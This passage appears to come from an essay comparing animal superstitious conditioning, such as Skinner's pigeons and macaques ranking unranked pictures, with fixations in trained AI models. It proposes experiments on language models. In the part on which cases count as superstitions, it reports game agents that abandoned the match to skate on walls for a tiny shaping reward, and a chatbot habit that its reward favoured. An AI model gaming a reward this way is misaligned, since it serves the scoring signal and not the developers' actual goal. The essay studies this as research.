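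The similarity between the learning rules is close. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed this rule for Pavlovian conditioning:

change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (reward − total strength of all cues present)

Rescorla later called the Rescorla-Wagner rule virtually identical to a standard rule for training simple networks. But two learners that share this rule can still differ in how superstitious they are. Suppose an animal's food arrives 30% of the time whether a light is on or off. Coincidences may strengthen the association between light and food at first, but food also comes when the light is off, which strengthens only the cage's association with food. Once the cage alone predicts food 30% of the time, the light adds nothing to the prediction, and its association returns to about zero. The false association lasts only if the learner rarely experiences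 the cage without the light, or stops learning too soon. The argument that a model's fixation is continuous with animal superstition therefore depends on the learner's experience as well as its learning rule.

### Superstition as a belief

*Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* (Kansala, Cicek and colleagues, 2026) describes superstitions as primarily beliefs, which people can hold without showing them in their behaviour at any given moment. People can also acquire them from their culture without conditioning. For example, someone may avoid breaking mirrors without ever having had bad luck after breaking one.

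The two can support each other. Kansala and colleagues suggest that in a drought, people try prayer first and turn to more extreme rituals as the drought goes on. Those rituals are then more likely to come just before the rain, so people credit them for it.

Experiments on people often measure only the belief. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe one in which some participants tried to keep the word "good" on a screen and others tried to stop the word "bad" from appearing, although nothing they did had any effect. Those who saw "bad" only every six minutes, or never, were more confident than the others that they controlled the word. This result is based on what participants said, so it doesn't show that any particular action became more frequent.

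Riegler (2007), in *Superstition in the Machine*, treats superstition as an attempt to impose order on something that has none. In one example, people looked at faces covered in random noise and judged whether each one was smiling. The experimenters had told them that half of the faces smiled, but none had a mouth. In many of the 20,000 trials, people were still sure they saw a smile. Riegler argues that induction and superstition use the same mental apparatus, and that machines designed to search for patterns would also be at risk of superstition, especially as they became more autonomous.

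None of the evidence on chatbot fixations shows a belief of this kind. Claude Haiku 4.5's denials of correct sums look more like triggered responses than beliefs. OpenAI's account of the goblins gives no sign that the model represented them as a way to earn reward. A model could hold such a belief, but researchers would need to test for it separately from the habit.

### Monkeys that ranked unranked pictures

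The most direct evidence that superstition can involve more than strengthened responses comes from an experiment with three rhesus macaques. In *Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement* (2022), Jin, Jensen and colleagues showed the monkeys two pictures at a time and let them touch one to earn drops of water. Each session used two new sets of five pictures. The learnable set had a hidden ranking, and touching the higher-ranked picture always earned water. The unlearnable set had no ranking. Trials from the two sets came in random order, with no cue to whether a trial was learnable.

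During training, the monkeys saw only four pairs from each set. In the learnable set, these were neighbours in the ranking (A with B, B with C, and so on). The test then used all ten possible pairs, and the monkeys were able to extend what they had learned to the new ones. This is already hard to explain by reward alone, because B and D are each the right choice in one of their two training pairs, yet B outranks D. *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2019) drew the conclusion in its title from an earlier version of this task.

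For the unlearnable set, the researchers used two reward schedules, with 20 sessions of each per monkey. On the neutral schedule, the chance of water matched the monkey's recent success on the learnable set, about 75%, whichever picture it touched. The other schedule discouraged preferences. The chance of water for touching a picture was

1 − 0.7ⁿ⁺¹

where n is the number of trials for which the monkey had left that picture unchosen. A picture it had just chosen paid off 30% of the time, one it had passed over once 51%, and one it had passed over twice 66%. A monkey that kept choosing its favourite would therefore lose water.

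The monkeys behaved as if the unlearnable pictures had a ranking too. The table gives their average results and those of Q-learning, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that stores an expected reward for each picture. "Steepness" measures how far apart the pictures were on a single scale, based on the choices made, and "carry-over" measures how well the order from training predicted choices in testing.

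| Schedule and measure | Monkeys | Q-learning | No real order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, steepness | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Neutral, carry-over | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Discouraging, steepness | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Discouraging, carry-over | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

On the neutral schedule, Q-learning formed an order about as steep as the monkeys', so accidental reward could explain much of the monkeys' order there. On the discouraging schedule, the algorithm's order disappeared but the monkeys' persisted, though only two of the three monkeys reliably carried it over to testing. The monkeys were also about as likely to stay with a picture after missing a reward as after getting one.

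Jin and colleagues conclude that monkeys infer abstract structure from random events. They suggest the animals may have generalised from the learnable set, since all three had spent between a month and several years on tasks with ranked pictures. If so, the false ranking came from a real regularity that the monkeys applied too widely, much as Tülu 3 extended its denials from false inventions to true ones. The researchers also suggest that animals may dislike conflicting evidence and learn less from feedback that contradicts an order they already adopted.

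The failure of Q-learning is weaker evidence for an inferred ranking than it seems. The researchers fitted the algorithm to each monkey's choices, including a "temperature" that sets how random its choices are. On the discouraging schedule, the best-fitting temperature was about 16 for one monkey and 22 for the other, compared with less than 0.1 on the neutral schedule. At a temperature of 16, ignoring any preference for left or right, the algorithm would choose a picture that was always rewarded over one that never was only 52% of the time, so the simulation was bound to look nearly random. The failure confirms that rewards didn't drive these choices, but the monkeys might have had stable preferences for some pictures over others, which would also produce an order and carry over to new pairs.

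An experiment with people gives some reason to doubt this. *Superstitious Ordering Despite Discouragement* showed natural images to one group and combinations of geometric shapes to another, on a schedule that discouraged preferences. Both groups still formed a consistent order, and the effect was marginally stronger for the shapes. People presumably have stronger likings among natural images, although they may have favourite shapes too. An optimised Q-learning algorithm could not reproduce these results either.

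On the discouraging schedule, the monkeys' preferences reduced their reward, so those preferences weren't superstitious in the strict sense, which requires behaviour to have no effect on reward. The strongest evidence for an inferred structure therefore comes from behaviour that doesn't meet the definition Burgos's networks satisfy.

### Comparing the cases

Machine habits differ from a pigeon's in whether the reward depended on the behaviour, whether the learner could discover that the behaviour didn't matter, and whether it is still learning when people observe the habit.

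| Case | Did reward depend on the behaviour? | Could the learner test alternatives? | Does learning normally continue in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skinner's pigeons | No | Yes, by doing something else | Yes |
| Monkeys on the discouraging schedule | Yes, fixed preferences earned less | Yes, by varying their choices | Yes |
| Qwen writing code under coin-toss rewards | No | Yes, in answers without code | No |
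| Game agents waiting in a far corner | Slightly, since waiting closer would have paid more | Yes | No |
| Classifier that relies on grass | Yes, using grass reduced the loss | Only through the pictures it received | No |
| ChatGPT mentioning goblins | Yes, the reward tended to favour them | Yes, during reinforcement learning | No |

Unlike the pigeon, the classifier gets the right answer with each training picture, so it doesn't have to try "camel" to find out that "cow" was correct. But it can't choose a picture of a cow on sand to test whether the background matters, while the pigeon can stop turning and see whether the food still comes.

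The last column shows why persistence is hard to compare. Skinner's bird could have learned from each of its 10,000 unrewarded hops. A chatbot with fixed weights could mention goblins a million times without any chance to learn, so the count would reflect how many people used it and wouldn't measure how hard the habit was to unlearn.

The nearest equivalent of extinction is further training without the reward, but that may leave a language model unchanged. Penalising the habit can remove it, but psychologists would classify that as punishment rather than extinction.

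### Which cases are superstitions?

Apart from Burgos's simulations, the clearest machine example of superstition in the strict sense is Qwen's increased use of code when its rewards were decided by coin toss. The increase persisted through training and had no effect on the reward. Skinner's mechanism may still not explain it, because the model already wrote code in most answers, and clipping may have strengthened that habit without chance pairings of code and reward.

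The shared rewards in Ubisoft's skating game also created suitable conditions for superstition, but Iskander and colleagues did not identify a specific superstitious habit. The agents that Bontrager and colleagues saw waiting in a far corner are a borderline case, because walking there delayed their next investment and may have been a way to time it.

Ubisoft's developers wanted players in their game to skate on the walls, so they gave the player with the ball a reward of at most 0.003 for doing so, compared with 2 for a point in the match. The agents stopped playing the game and skated on the walls instead. Skating on the walls did earn the reward, so it wasn't a superstition, though a spectator might have called it one.

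The model's goblin habit is closer to the wall skating than to the pigeons' behavior. OpenAI's reward tended to score answers with creature words higher, so the habit tended to increase reward while the model was learning it. It is a superstition only in the loose sense that it continued where it served no purpose.

The grass classifier also fits only the loose sense, because grass did predict cows in its training pictures. Another game that Bontrager and colleagues used is similar, in that the first nine mints are safe to eat and the tenth is fatal. An agent that eats the tenth mint has relied on a regularity that held nine times, whereas Skinner's birds had no such regularity.

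Tülu 3 learned the phrase "I hope it is correct" by imitating examples, without requiring a reward for it. This is more like a custom people pick up from each other, such as avoiding broken mirrors, than like a pigeon's turning.

### What the comparison predicts

A developer could test whether a fixation depends on reward alone by using the discouraging schedule used with the monkeys. The developer would take two equally good ways of opening an answer and reward each one less when the model has used it recently. If the preference depends on reward alone, it should shrink, as it did for Q-learning. If it survived many updates, something other than reward would have to be maintaining it.

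Researchers could also run the monkey experiment on a language model without changing its weights. In one long conversation, they would show it pairs of invented symbols, give random feedback on its choices, and then test it on new pairs. If its choices followed a consistent order that carried over to the new pairs, this would show that a trained model can impose structure on noise within a conversation. If Jin and colleagues' generalisation account is right, the false order should be stronger when the conversation also includes a set of symbols with a real ranking.

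A third test is whether a habit leaves a trace after it disappears. Animals usually relearn an extinguished response faster than they first learned it, and Burgos lists this among the effects his family of networks has reproduced. If machine fixations are similar, a model that has lost a habit through further training should relearn it in fewer updates than a comparable model that never had it would need to learn it.

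The brain may also have a way to limit the learning of false patterns. Jin, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Neuron Encoding of Learnability in the Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, recorded from neurons in a region near the front of the monkey brain. Before the outcome of a trial, these neurons signalled whether the pictures came from a learnable or an unlearnable set, and the signal was stronger when monkeys were better at avoiding learning an order that wasn't there. This is a correlation, so the signal may not be what prevents the false learning. Researchers could look for a similar signal inside language models and check whether models with a stronger signal pick up fewer habits from random rewards.
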